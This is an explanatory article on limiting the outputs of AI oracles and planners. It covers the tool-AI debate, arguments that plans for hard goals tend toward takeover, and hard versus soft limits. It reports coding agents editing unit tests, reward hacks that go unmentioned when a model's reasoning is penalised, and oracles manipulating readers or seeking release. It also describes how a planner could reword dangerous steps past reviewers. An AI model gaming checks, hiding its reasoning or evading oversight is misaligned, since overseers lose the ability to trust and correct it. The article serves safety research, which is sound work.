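# Limiting the Outputs of AI Oracles and Planners to Prevent Dangerous Plans

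## What an oracle or planner is, and how a plan can be dangerous

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. A planner searches for a sequence of actions for people or machines to carry out. A chatbot that explains a blood test works as an oracle, and route-finding software works as a planner. Researchers have long considered both a safer way to use very capable AI because neither acts on the world directly and people decide what to do.

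This safety is incomplete because answers and plans have effects once somebody reads or follows them. Researchers have therefore proposed limits on the output. Some restrict an answer to a few bits of information, or a plan to approved actions or a maximum length. Others change how training scores the output. Choosing among these limits requires some idea of how an answer or plan can do damage.

A plan here means any sequence of actions aimed at some result, including sequences with branches such as "if the first drug fails, try the second". A search generates candidate plans, scores them and keeps the best one it has found, usually without examining every possible plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) uses route-finding as an illustration. A standard method called A* extends the most promising partial route first, judging each by its length so far plus an estimate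 of the distance remaining. A faster variant, weighted A*, guarantees only that its route is no longer than a known multiple of the shortest one. Two programs with the same map and scoring rule can therefore return different routes because they search differently.

Optimization pressure is how strongly a search or training process selects for a high score. The stronger it is, the more likely the process is to find loopholes in the scoring rule. Suppose one candidate in a million exploits a loophole and thereby outscores every candidate that doesn't. If a search samples n candidates at random and returns the top scorer, the chance that it returns one that exploits a loophole is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. That chance is about one in 100,000 for ten candidates and 99.995 percent for ten million. The scoring rule is the same in both cases, so its good record under a weak search is poor evidence of how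 it will perform under a strong one.

### The 2012 exchange over tool AI

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote an early systematic study of oracles, *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They defined an oracle as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They examined methods of controlling one and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design.

In May of the same year Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In one part, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he accused the institute of overlooking a simpler kind of system, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic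 and displays the best one. The driver is free to ignore that route, and its score doesn't depend on whether the driver follows it.

Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool using two short programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given data D. An agent then executes A. A tool reports A to the user, along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that also score well on P. Programmers can leave out the execution step wherever they can separate it from the calculation, which Karnofsky thought was possible in nearly all existing software. He also distinguished the tool from the oracles in the institute's discussions, which he understood to be agents trapped in a box. A tool has no instruction that rewards misleading anyone, so its errors should be accidental, such as misinterpreting a question.

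Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that "just make suggestions" sounds safe in English, but nobody had yet turned it into a safe program. He called the proposed system a planning oracle and listed four things that remained unexplained: how it would work out what the user wants, predict consequences, find good plans without trying all of them, and explain its choice. Explaining a choice can be much harder than showing a map on a screen. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, for example, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Yudkowsky also imagined a planner that proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, where people cannot check for themselves that the protein folds as the planner predicts.

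In a comment on Karnofsky's post, he allowed for some difference in safety between tools and agents, but he expected a badly specified search to go wrong in much the same way whether it was called a tool or an agent.

### Two ways for an answer to do harm

The 2012 exchange mixed two hazards that call for different limits. One is an answer chosen for its effect on the reader. Yudkowsky took an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is certain and near, the patient dies by suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. This answer can get a perfect score because the search rates each text by what happens after somebody reads it, which makes the text itself an action.

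Changing what the oracle is scored on replaces one problem with another. An oracle scored on how accurate the reader's expectations turn out to be can do well by making a self-fulfilling prediction, and one scored on how good the outcome is can do better with a useful falsehood than with the truth. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists less obvious cases, such as answers that lead users to ask easier questions, or that make the world simpler and so easier to predict. A designer can address this hazard by making the score independent of the reader's reaction, or by limiting the answer to too few bits to have much influence.

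The other hazard, the plan-level hazard, is harm that comes from what a plan contains, whether or not the system that wrote it wanted anything. The search may not take the reader into account. It looks for the plan most likely to reach the stated goal, and the system reports that plan truthfully. People then cause damage by carrying it out, because the damage helped reach the goal or did little to hinder it, and the score did not count it. A commenter on Karnofsky's post returned to the Google Maps example, arguing that driving directions are probably fine, but that people who follow long, complicated directions for something important without understanding the reasons could unknowingly help a takeover.

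Karnofsky's tool protects fairly well against manipulation, since its score need not involve the reader. It protects much less against plans that are themselves dangerous. The tool calculates A in the same way as the agent, so it can also arrive at a disastrous action, but it prints A instead of performing it, which gives a person a chance to look first.

### Why a plan that works might be dangerous by default

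Some researchers think nearly every plan that achieves a hard enough goal would also do terrible harm. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, reconstructed the argument from a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth.

The argument starts from an imaginary list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each one is to work. Most possible plans achieve nothing. Among those that work, most include acquiring resources, and most rely on something that keeps choosing actions for their expected results, because this is a simple and general way to get difficult things done. Raemon and Wentworth call it consequentialism. Most of the many ways to acquire resources disregard what people care about, since human values are complicated and a plan needs a lot of detail to respect them. Harmful plans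 therefore outnumber good ones among the plans that work. This argument doesn't assume an agent, so it applies even to an honest oracle with no wishes of its own, which would be drawing from the same list when asked for a plan that works.

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger (2023) considers a plan drawn at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that could be written in some formal language. The only thing known about the plan is that it would achieve a technological goal far beyond human ability, such as inventing whole-brain emulation (running a human brain as software). Bensinger expects that carrying out the plan would, with very high probability, kill everyone, though he grants that a small minority of such plans are exceptions. Success at something so hard usually takes enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also likelier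 to succeed if it includes steps that gather as many resources as possible and remove threats. Such steps endanger people because their bodies, food and air are resources, and because they might build a rival AI.

The weighting is needed because "most plans" has no definite meaning without a rule for counting them. In the usual weighting of this type, a plan that takes L bits to write gets weight 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves its weight. If the shortest successful plan that ignores human welfare takes L bits, and the shortest one that respects it takes L + k, then the respectful plan has 2^(−k) times the weight of the other. For k = 30, that is about one billionth. The calculation is crude because it compares only two plans, but it shows how plans that respect complicated values can be rare under this weighting. The argument is weaker if k is small, and a plan might respect human values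 in relatively few extra bits by referring to people and rules that already exist. Nobody in this debate has measured k.

The goal also has to be hard. *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) describes a hard task as one with a large space of possible action sequences, only a very small fraction of which succeed. Its obstacles are new and varied, and it can be specified only by its outcome. A cake recipe specifies actions, whereas a request for a cake without a recipe specifies an outcome. Nobody knows the steps to a cure for cancer, so a request for one can specify only the outcome. If a goal is easy, an ordinary plan works and grabbing extra resources adds little, so the argument does not apply.

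Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained in a comment on Raemon's post why plans for hard goals tend to contain something that reasons. A full plan for a research project would need a branch for every possible result of every experiment, including any new theory that result required. Even chess has too many possible continuations to plan this way. Another commenter looked for a predictable opening by following the most common moves in recorded games, and found that the chance of play staying on that line fell to about 20 percent after six moves.

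Soares concluded that an oracle has four possible outputs in such cases:

- no plan found;
- memory and time exhausted;
- a plan that involves running a reasoner as events unfold;
- a request for live observations, in return for one obscure action at a time.

Plans that fail are useless. If a plan includes a reasoner, its safety depends on that reasoner, and even a very short plan can start one. If the oracle chooses each action from live observations, it is effectively an agent. Soares was not certain that curing cancer requires either approach, because an enormous amount of fast trial and error might find a cure without them.

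The premise that good plans are rare has the least evidence, and commenters on the post disagreed about how much rarity matters. One argued that it is a modest obstacle as long as people can recognize a good plan. Finding one plan in 100 takes about 7 bits of selection, and finding one in ten billion takes about 33. Machine learning might supply those bits by training a model to imitate human judgments of plans and then optimizing plans against the model. A critic answered that if judging a plan takes ten hours, waiting for a single good example among 100 million would take about 100,000 years. (For one in ten billion, it would take more than ten million years.) The first commenter replied that training need not wait for a good example, because people can say which of two bad plans is better, and guessed that the real requirement was between 1,000 and 100,000 bits. They did not resolve the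 disagreement. Even if the method works, a model of human approval is another scoring rule, and strong optimization can exploit its gaps too.

### Where the argument starts to hold

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, responded to Raemon's post by replacing the goal "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster". The argument keeps its form but reaches a false conclusion, since chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing any resources. Ngo then considered a series of increasingly ambitious tasks: writing a poem of Shakespeare's quality, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about prime numbers), building a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, building a ten-trillion-dollar company, and eventually taking over the galaxy. He thought the argument very likely fails for the poem and probably fails for the Riemann hypothesis, and he was willing to concede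 that it holds for taking over the galaxy. Because the argument has the same structure for every task, that structure can't show whether curing cancer is on the dangerous side. Finding a cure may take a lot of agency for humans, but humans are also badly suited to many kinds of abstract thinking, which is how fairly simple programs came to beat them at chess.

Ngo's doubt about the lower rungs is supported by the fact that, at least in mathematics, difficulty alone does not make a plan dangerous. A proof can be extremely hard to find and still do nothing to the world when mathematicians accept it. Barnett and Gillen's examples of large scientific efforts include both the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Apollo program, but only Apollo required people to build and launch rockets.

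A commenter suggested to Ngo that the risk depends on both how tricky a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the line should fall at that level of trickiness rather than at half of it or ten times as much, and nobody had a number. Other commenters offered an explanation that is more useful for choosing limits. A chess program is safe because chess moves are the only actions it can consider. If a general system that knows about the world outside the board is asked for a plan to win, the candidates may include drugging the grandmaster. On this account, simple systems like the chess program are safe because of a restriction on what their plans can contain, and removing that restriction would make them unsafe.

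Ngo accepted that an arbitrarily powerful optimizer is dangerous whatever its task. He asked whether the first system able to do a given task would also be dangerous, since it might be far better at science than at taking over. The exchange ended without an answer.

### How the system selects a plan

Alex Turner, whose doctoral research was on why AI systems might seek power, raised a more basic objection in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026). Instrumental convergence is the thesis that most goals give an AI reason to take similar actions, such as gaining power. The argument about cancer plans is a separate claim that most plans that achieve a single hard goal are dangerous. Turner called this success-conditioned convergence, and argued that it can't be used to predict what an AI will do without specifying how the AI selects a plan. "Psychology" in the title means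 anything that affects this selection, including the search algorithm.

Write the selection as a function f that takes the set of possible plans and returns one of them. People who say that the danger lies in the task itself are assuming, according to Turner, this particular function:

f_pure-success(Plans) = argmax over p in Plans of SuccessProbability(p)

In words, f returns whichever plan is most likely to succeed and ignores everything else about it. Another function could search the same set, pass over the unsafe plans and return the best of the rest, with a lower chance of success. Turner calls the difference the alignment tax:

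alignment tax = (highest success probability among all plans) − (highest success probability among safe plans)

How much harder it is to find a safe plan that works depends on the world. If no safe plan can achieve the goal, as when the goal is itself an atrocity, the danger is in the task. If safe plans are easy to find, any danger comes from how the system selects a plan. Most interesting goals fall somewhere between, and the danger then depends on whether the system does the extra work needed to find a safe plan.

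Bensinger's random draw is also a selection rule, and it behaves differently from f_pure-success. Suppose 999 dangerous plans each have a 90 percent chance of success and a single safe plan has a 91 percent chance. A random draw with equal weights returns a dangerous plan 99.9 percent of the time, while the maximizer returns the safe one. If instead one dangerous plan is slightly more likely to succeed than 999 safe ones, the random draw nearly always returns a safe plan, while the maximizer always returns the dangerous one. The risk therefore depends on the proportion of dangerous plans when a system resembles a random draw, and on the tax when it resembles a maximizer.

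A commenter on Turner's post replied that a count of possibilities can still be a good first explanation. If an open sliding door connects two equal containers of gas, whoever closes it will practically never trap more than 55 percent of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements of the particles look like that. A device that tracked particles and moved the door extremely fast could do it, but we can predict the usual result without studying the person at the door. Similarly, the commenter argued, dangerous plans might be so numerous that any ordinary way of selecting a plan would pick one, and Turner had not shown otherwise. Turner answered that it is still a mistake to blame the set of plans alone, and that the size of the tax determines how much the selection matters.

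Turner is right about the logic, since when a safe and successful plan exists, something has to select a dangerous plan instead. Bensinger's full argument is less vulnerable to this objection than the slogan, because it includes a separate premise that current machine learning is on track to produce things more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans a civilization of brilliant humans would write. The argument depends mostly on that premise, which could be false. Turner leaves open the weaker conjecture that optimizing hard for success will by default produce systems that select dangerous plans, in large part because dangerous plans are so common.

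The weaker conjecture is reason enough to limit outputs, and Turner's function shows where limits can act. A hard limit, which makes some outputs impossible to produce, shrinks the set of plans before the search begins. A soft penalty, which lowers the score of some outputs but leaves them available, changes what the search maximizes. Either can reduce the chance of success, by an amount that depends on the task. Confining a chess program to chess moves doesn't weaken its play, but a cap that rules out every workable route to a cure makes finding one impossible. Turner also assumed, for the sake of argument, that the safety constraint was correct, but real constraints have gaps. If one permitted plan in a million is dangerous and outscores the rest, a search through ten candidates will almost certainly miss it, while a search through ten million will almost certainly return it.

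## How to test a limit on plans, and what it costs

A limit that has worked well so far may have been tested only against weak searches. To judge how it will do against a strong search, it helps to ask whether the limit is hard or soft, what enforces it, whether it still works after repeated use, and whether it bounds harm or only something that usually goes with harm. People can often answer these questions before running the system.

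### Whether the limit is hard or soft

Suppose a planner scores each plan by its estimated chance of success and subtracts 0.2 if the plan uses a forbidden method. A forbidden plan with a 95 percent chance of success then scores 0.75, which is lower than a permitted plan with an 80 percent chance but higher than one with a 70 percent chance. The soft penalty therefore fails to rule out forbidden plans on hard tasks, where permitted plans are less likely to succeed. If the arguments about cancer plans are right, hard tasks also have the most dangerous plans.

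Raising the penalty above 1 ranks every forbidden plan below every permitted one, because no plan can score above 1. But the planner will still return a forbidden plan if its search finds nothing else, whereas a hard limit would make it return no plan.

Under a hard limit, the planner still optimizes just as strongly over the permitted plans, and it judges any harmful plan that the designer forgot to exclude by the same standard as the harmless ones. A designer using a soft penalty needs to know how much a plan can gain by incurring it, while one using a hard limit needs to know which plans the limit still permits.

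### What enforces the limit

A designer can train a planner to use only approved actions, or have a separate program reject any plan with an unapproved step. The trained behavior may fail in unfamiliar situations, and later training may gradually undo it. The separate program applies the same rule no matter how the planner changes.

The planner must not be able to alter the test. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites reports of coding agents that modified unit tests, the small automatic checks on a program, to improve their benchmark results. It also describes a hypothetical case in which power-grid software edits the simulator meant to test it.

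A checker can also fail without being tampered with. A checker trained to recognize dangerous plans will wrongly pass some of them, and a strong search can find those plans. External enforcement prevents the planner from rewriting the rule, but the rule can still have gaps.

### Whether it holds over many requests

Limits usually apply to one output at a time, but users can combine outputs. If a planner can write only ten steps per request, a user can keep asking for the next ten and have a 200-step plan after 20 requests. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one of about a million (2²⁰) possibilities. A limit on each output bounds the total only if the number of requests is also limited.

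Small failure rates also add up over many requests. If a limit lets through a harmful plan in one of every 10,000 requests on average, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 requests is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63 percent. Over a million requests, the limit would let through about 100 harmful plans.

The user can make this worse by asking for many plans and keeping the one with the best predicted result. This selection is part of the search and adds optimization pressure that the designer never measured. A test of only one output per request won't detect it.

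### Whether it bounds harm

Many limits control something that is easy to measure and often accompanies harm. For example, a designer might cap the length of plans because longer plans have more room for dangerous steps. But "run this program" is a single step, and that program could take any number of dangerous steps. A strong search can find plans that satisfy the limit but are just as harmful, which is a form of reward hacking.

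Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, describes reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. It is hard to measure because researchers usually rely on people or language models to spot it, and both can be unreliable. Efroni instead planted loopholes in a benchmark of terminal and coding tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one. The experiments compared frontier models and varied how much the prompt disclosed about the loophole, to see whether a warning also prevents exploits its writer did not anticipate. Someone testing a limit on plans could similarly leave a known, harmless loophole in the rule and count how often the planner uses it as the search gets stronger.

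The strength of the search matters because more capable models are better at finding shortcuts during training, according to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*. The researchers built four "vulnerability games", each with its own loopholes. But more capable models don't always cheat more in use. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Even if those models cheat less, the gaps in a rule remain, and a designer who relies on the models' behavior needs to repeat the test when the model changes.

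A limit that bounds harm also needs a definition of harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, start from the baseline value V∅, the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the system. Anything below this is harmful, but a robot that knocks over a vase is below it too. They therefore add the orthogonal value V⊥, the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. In the building game Minecraft, that might mean replacing a carefully built city with random blocks. Performance V is then catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

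V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

In the small grid-world example, V∅ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so performance at or below 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5. The definition uses averages, which can hide rare disasters. A system that normally matches the baseline but has a 1 percent chance of losing everything would average about 7.72, which is catastrophic only to degree 0.01. Anyone setting a limit therefore has to check the worst outcomes as well as the average.

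### How to measure the cost

A limit prevents the planner from expressing some tasks, lowers its success on the rest, and requires people to spend time on checking. It is best to measure these three effects separately, on a sample of real requests.

Suppose a planner succeeds on 160 of 200 requests without a limit. Its designer then restricts it to approved actions, which cannot express 40 of the requests, including 30 on which it used to succeed. On the other 160, its successes fall from 130 to 120. The planner has lost 40 successes in total, 30 of them because actions are missing. A better search could recover some of the other 10, but none of the 30.

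Suppose a person also reviews every step. If the 160 remaining plans have 20 steps each and a review takes three minutes per step, the reviewer needs 160 hours, or 80 minutes for each successful plan. The planner's success rate doesn't include this time, so a benchmark that reports only success will make step-by-step approval appear to take no time.

Some failures matter more than others. If the planner was built to handle the 40 impossible requests, a success rate of 75 percent on the others does little to make up for failing those. The measured loss in performance can also differ from Turner's alignment tax, which compares the best plan of all with the best safe plan. A real limit blocks some safe plans, which can make the loss larger than the tax, and misses some unsafe ones, which can make it smaller.

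### How much information a safe score needs

A designer could try to avoid these drawbacks by leaving the plans unrestricted and improving the score until the highest-scoring plan is also safe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues calculate a lower bound on how much information this would take. They study objectives that reward only the outcome, not how the system reached it, as any request for a cancer cure must.

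In the model, the true reward r* assigns each outcome a number between −1 and 1 according to how much the designer really wants it. The system instead maximizes r̂, an approximation that the designer has to fix in advance. The system knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy, or complete rule for acting, with the highest expected r̂.

They call performance catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a safety threshold V†. Two reference values help to place the threshold. The higher, V₀, is the best that a policy can do if it is chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. The lower, V̄, is the best that a capable system can do by maximizing a reward function that contains no such information. In this model, catastrophe results from a system's competence. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network will just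 fall over, but a superintelligent robot that uses an untrained network as its reward function may rearrange the world into whatever that network scores highly.

Theorem 1 states that a reward function can keep such a system at or above the threshold only if it contains enough information about what the designer wants. The minimum rises as the threshold moves further above what an uninformed reward function would achieve, and as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about. In symbols:

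I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p_max) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here I(r*; r̂) is the mutual information, the number of bits that r̂ contains about r*. The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable system trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face, and p_max is the highest attainability of any outcome. The standard deviation σ̄ measures how much the true reward varies when the system maximizes the best uninformed reward function. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are:

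D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the uninformed value V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, and the attainability is one in a million. Then

D = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits

and dividing by one in a million gives about 2.3 million bits.

A simple case shows why attainability has so much effect. Suppose every outcome gets one of a million labels at random, and the system will be able to reach only the outcomes with one particular label. The designer doesn't know which label, so the reward function has to rank a good outcome first in each of the million groups. The designer therefore has to supply about 2.33 bits for every group, although the system will use only one group.

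The 2.3 million bits would fit in a file of about 290 kilobytes. If the designer collects them by asking people which of two outcomes they prefer, each answer supplies at most one bit, so at one minute per answer the work takes at least 39,000 hours. That is expensive, but a large company could afford it.

Marklund and colleagues expect realistic cases to be far worse. For a coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. The bound would reach terabytes for each outcome only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare. Lowering the uninformed value from 0.01 to one in a million raises the bound to just 9 million bits, because it depends on the logarithm of that value. Lowering the attainability to one in a billion raises the bound more, to 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Nobody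 has measured these quantities for a real system.

### The assumption of independent rewards

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution. Under that assumption, a system told that a blackout on Monday is bad would learn nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. But human preferences about different outcomes are related, and a short rule such as "nobody should die" covers an enormous number of outcomes.

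Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and partly relax the assumption in a second theorem. They sort outcomes into known groups, with the same reward for every outcome in a group and independent rewards for different groups. The formula stays the same, except that p_max becomes the highest chance of reaching any group. They argue that this may not help much, because if the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable, the group is no easier to reach than one of its members.

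That is also an extreme case. Suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being reachable. The chance that at least one is reachable is then about one in a thousand, and the bound in the worked example falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. How much a designer has to specify therefore depends heavily on how preferences generalize, and the second theorem covers only a simple form of generalization. It also treats the groups as unrelated, although real preferences about different groups are related.

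Limits on plans offer another way around the theorem, which assumes that the set of reachable outcomes is unrelated to what the designer wants. A well-chosen hard limit makes that assumption false, because it puts many bad outcomes out of reach while leaving good ones available. The designer then supplies information by choosing which plans to permit as well as by setting the reward. Marklund and colleagues suggest changing a different assumption, that the designer fixes the reward in advance. A system that keeps asking people about uncertain outcomes could learn about the ones that matter as it encounters them, but this would take more human time.

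### Goldilocks' Law

If a perfect score is out of reach, a designer can limit how hard the system pursues an imperfect one. Marklund and colleagues model this with a starting distribution P₀, which gives equal weight to the best policies that someone could choose without any information. The system then picks the distribution P that maximizes

λ × (expected r̂ under P) − D(P ‖ P₀)

The second term penalizes moving away from P₀, and λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the system stays at P₀ and achieves V₀. As λ grows, the system puts more weight on policies with a high expected r̂. It multiplies each policy's starting weight by e^(λ × expected r̂), then rescales the weights so they add up to one.

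Under Goldilocks' Law, however few bits the reward function may contain, there is some reward function and some positive λ for which the system does better than V₀. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in how good they really are. By Theorem 1, an unconstrained system falls below the safety threshold if its reward function contains too little information. Where both results apply, some constraint is better than either none or total constraint.

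A made-up example shows the shape of the curve. Of 10,000 equally weighted plans, 9,000 do nothing, and their score and true value are both 0. Another 999 are good, and their score and true value are both 1. The last plan exploits a loophole and has a score of 2 but a true value of −1.

| Optimization pressure λ | Chance of the loophole plan | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
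| 0 | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4.5% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 52% | 1.52 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 96% | 1.96 | −0.91 |

The score keeps rising after the true value has started to fall, so a designer who watches only the score can't tell when to stop.

Goldilocks' Law doesn't solve this problem, because it proves that a good level of pressure exists but gives no way to find it. The proof adds random noise to a faint copy of the true reward, then shows that a little pressure improves the average result. A real score's errors may all lean in one direction, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful level of pressure for every such score. The guaranteed improvement may also be tiny. In practice, developers keep a model close to an earlier version or stop training early, and Marklund and colleagues note that both methods also limit how much value the system can produce.

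### What happens when a penalty falls on the text

A small training run at Google shows how pressure on what a model writes can change the writing without removing the behavior behind it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses this existing run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training also acts on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

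During training, the model openly discussed shortcuts 61 percent less, as measured by how often its reasoning used terms related to hacking. But features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions, and the share of reward hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the training process, open discussion stayed about the same, which is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

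If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent as those features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, and those mentioned openly would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Somebody who read only the reasoning would have seen fewer hacks even though the total had risen.

A penalty on the text of a plan could fail in the same way. Suppose a planner loses points whenever a plan contains phrases such as "disable the alarm". Optimization then favors plans that still disable the alarm but describe it differently, perhaps as "maintenance on the monitoring system", and reviewers no longer see the phrase that would have alerted them.

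A model can leave a thought out of its reasoning and still act on it, but a plan has to include instructions for every step, because whoever carries it out needs them. The planner can rename a dangerous step, split it up or put it inside a program, but it can't leave the step out. It may still omit explanations, expected side effects and warnings, since the plan works just as well without them. A designer should therefore penalize the planner for what the steps would do, and not for explaining them candidly. Google's result comes from one small run that did not involve plans, so the size of the effect could be quite different for plans.

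### Why people remove costly limits

A limit also has to stay in place. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that there is constant pressure to turn systems that only advise people into systems that act. Part of the reason is that people are slower and more expensive than software, so a company that waits for someone to approve each action will tend to lose to a competitor that doesn't. The planner in the earlier example needs 160 hours of review for 120 successful plans. A rival who drops the review saves those hours and may see no harm for years.

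Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more capable. An agent can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which experiment to try next, and it can learn from the results. A system that only answers questions has to work with whatever people give it. Even a developer who only wants better answers therefore has a reason to let the system take these actions.

Companies may resist this pressure. Laws, insurers and customers can make removing a limit expensive, and a company that has seen a serious accident may decide that the limit is worth 160 hours. But the pressure is strongest on the limits with the most visible burden, and people can give in gradually, first by skipping the review of routine steps and then by calling more steps routine. A somewhat weaker limit that people keep may prevent more harm than a strict one that they switch off after six months.

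## Limiting an answer to a few bits

A yes-or-no answer leaves an oracle little room to persuade anyone. An answer's bandwidth is the amount of information it can carry, and an answer of b bits selects one of 2^b possibilities. Armstrong and O'Rourke based their low-bandwidth oracle design on this idea in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017).

The case for the low-bandwidth design starts from a deliberately pessimistic model, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and gives whichever output earns the most reward. At least one possible output would lead users to release the oracle, and release earns the maximum reward. An oracle free to choose any output will therefore always give that one. The low-bandwidth design is a hard limit because it removes that output from the oracle's options.

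### The procedure

1. Write a list of allowed answers.
2. Check each answer, and remove any that might lead to the oracle's release.
3. Fix the reward, including when and how to calculate it.
4. Ask the question, act on the answer, wait for the result, pay the reward and end the episode.
5. Only then ask the next question.

Ordinary software can enforce the list. For example, the oracle can return a number from 1 to 32 and a separate program can print the matching text, so the oracle has no control over the wording. Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a shortcut for general questions, in which people estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow anything shorter. This avoids writing a list, but it means nobody has read the possible answers in advance, and safety depends on the estimate.

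Their example of a reward is for the question of which company's stock will do best over the next week:

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

Here |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the final rank of the company the oracle named. With 32 companies, the oracle earns 1 for naming the best one, about 0.97 for the second best and 0 for the worst.

For some questions, people have nothing to compare the result with, as when the oracle picks a research project and they fund it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second, randomly chosen project and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, which people can judge entirely subjectively.

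### Why the reward has to end with the episode

An oracle that collects reward over many questions could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. Chess offers a small model of this problem. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposed training one kind of chess adviser to help a player win and another to make the player lose, without telling the player which is which. Armstrong was a co-author, and by then the group considered oracles only moderately promising and likely to work for a short time at best.

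A typical chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so naming one takes about five bits. Even with so few bits, the hostile adviser can recommend strong moves until the player trusts it, then suggest a move that looks good but loses a few turns later. The adviser gains from this because its reward depends on the whole game. If training scored each suggestion separately, and no later move affected that score, the adviser would gain nothing by building trust. Miller and colleagues wanted to measure how message length changes the outcome, but they reported no experiments.

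Writing a one-episode reward is easy, but it is much harder to know that training has produced an oracle that cares about only one episode. This problem came up in the discussion of *Contest*, in which Armstrong (2019) offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask an oracle. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, compared a system that values only its own reward with one that values its copies' rewards equally. Tests on familiar questions could hardly tell them apart. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that a reward that makes manipulation pointless doesn't guarantee that training will find a model that never manipulates. He wanted instead to reason about which models training would select.

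The list withstands this objection better than the episode rule does, because the printing program blocks any unlisted answer whatever the oracle's motive. The episode rule works only if training has given the oracle the intended motive.

### Questions whose answers come true when given

People read the answer and act on it, which can change the very thing they asked about. (A counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, avoids this.) Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". The answer that would score best if the oracle stayed silent must also score best once the oracle has spoken:

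argmax over o′ of E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax over o′ of E[R(o′)]

The symbol o′ ranges over the allowed answers, E is the expected value, and o = ∅ means the oracle gave a blank answer. The left side is the best answer in a world where the oracle is silent, and the right side is the best answer in a world where people hear it.

One question that passes this test is which of 1,024 sections of a finished program contains the most serious bug. The answer affects where experts look, but it doesn't change where the bug is.

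*Underspecification of Oracle AI* illustrates self-fulfilling prophecies with a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. Suppose companies A, B and C would rise by 5, 4 and 1 percent if the oracle said nothing, and that naming a company attracts buyers who add 3 percentage points to its rise. If the oracle names A, A rises by 8 percent and the answer is correct. If it names B, B rises by 7 percent against A's 5, so that answer is also correct. Both answers earn the full reward, so the oracle scores no higher for naming the company that would have won anyway. If the announcement added 5 points, naming C would also be correct. If it added only half a point, A would be the only correct answer.

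A designer can therefore compare the likely effect of an announcement with the gap between the top two candidates. One of Armstrong's sample questions for the contest reduces that effect by having the programmer invest discreetly.

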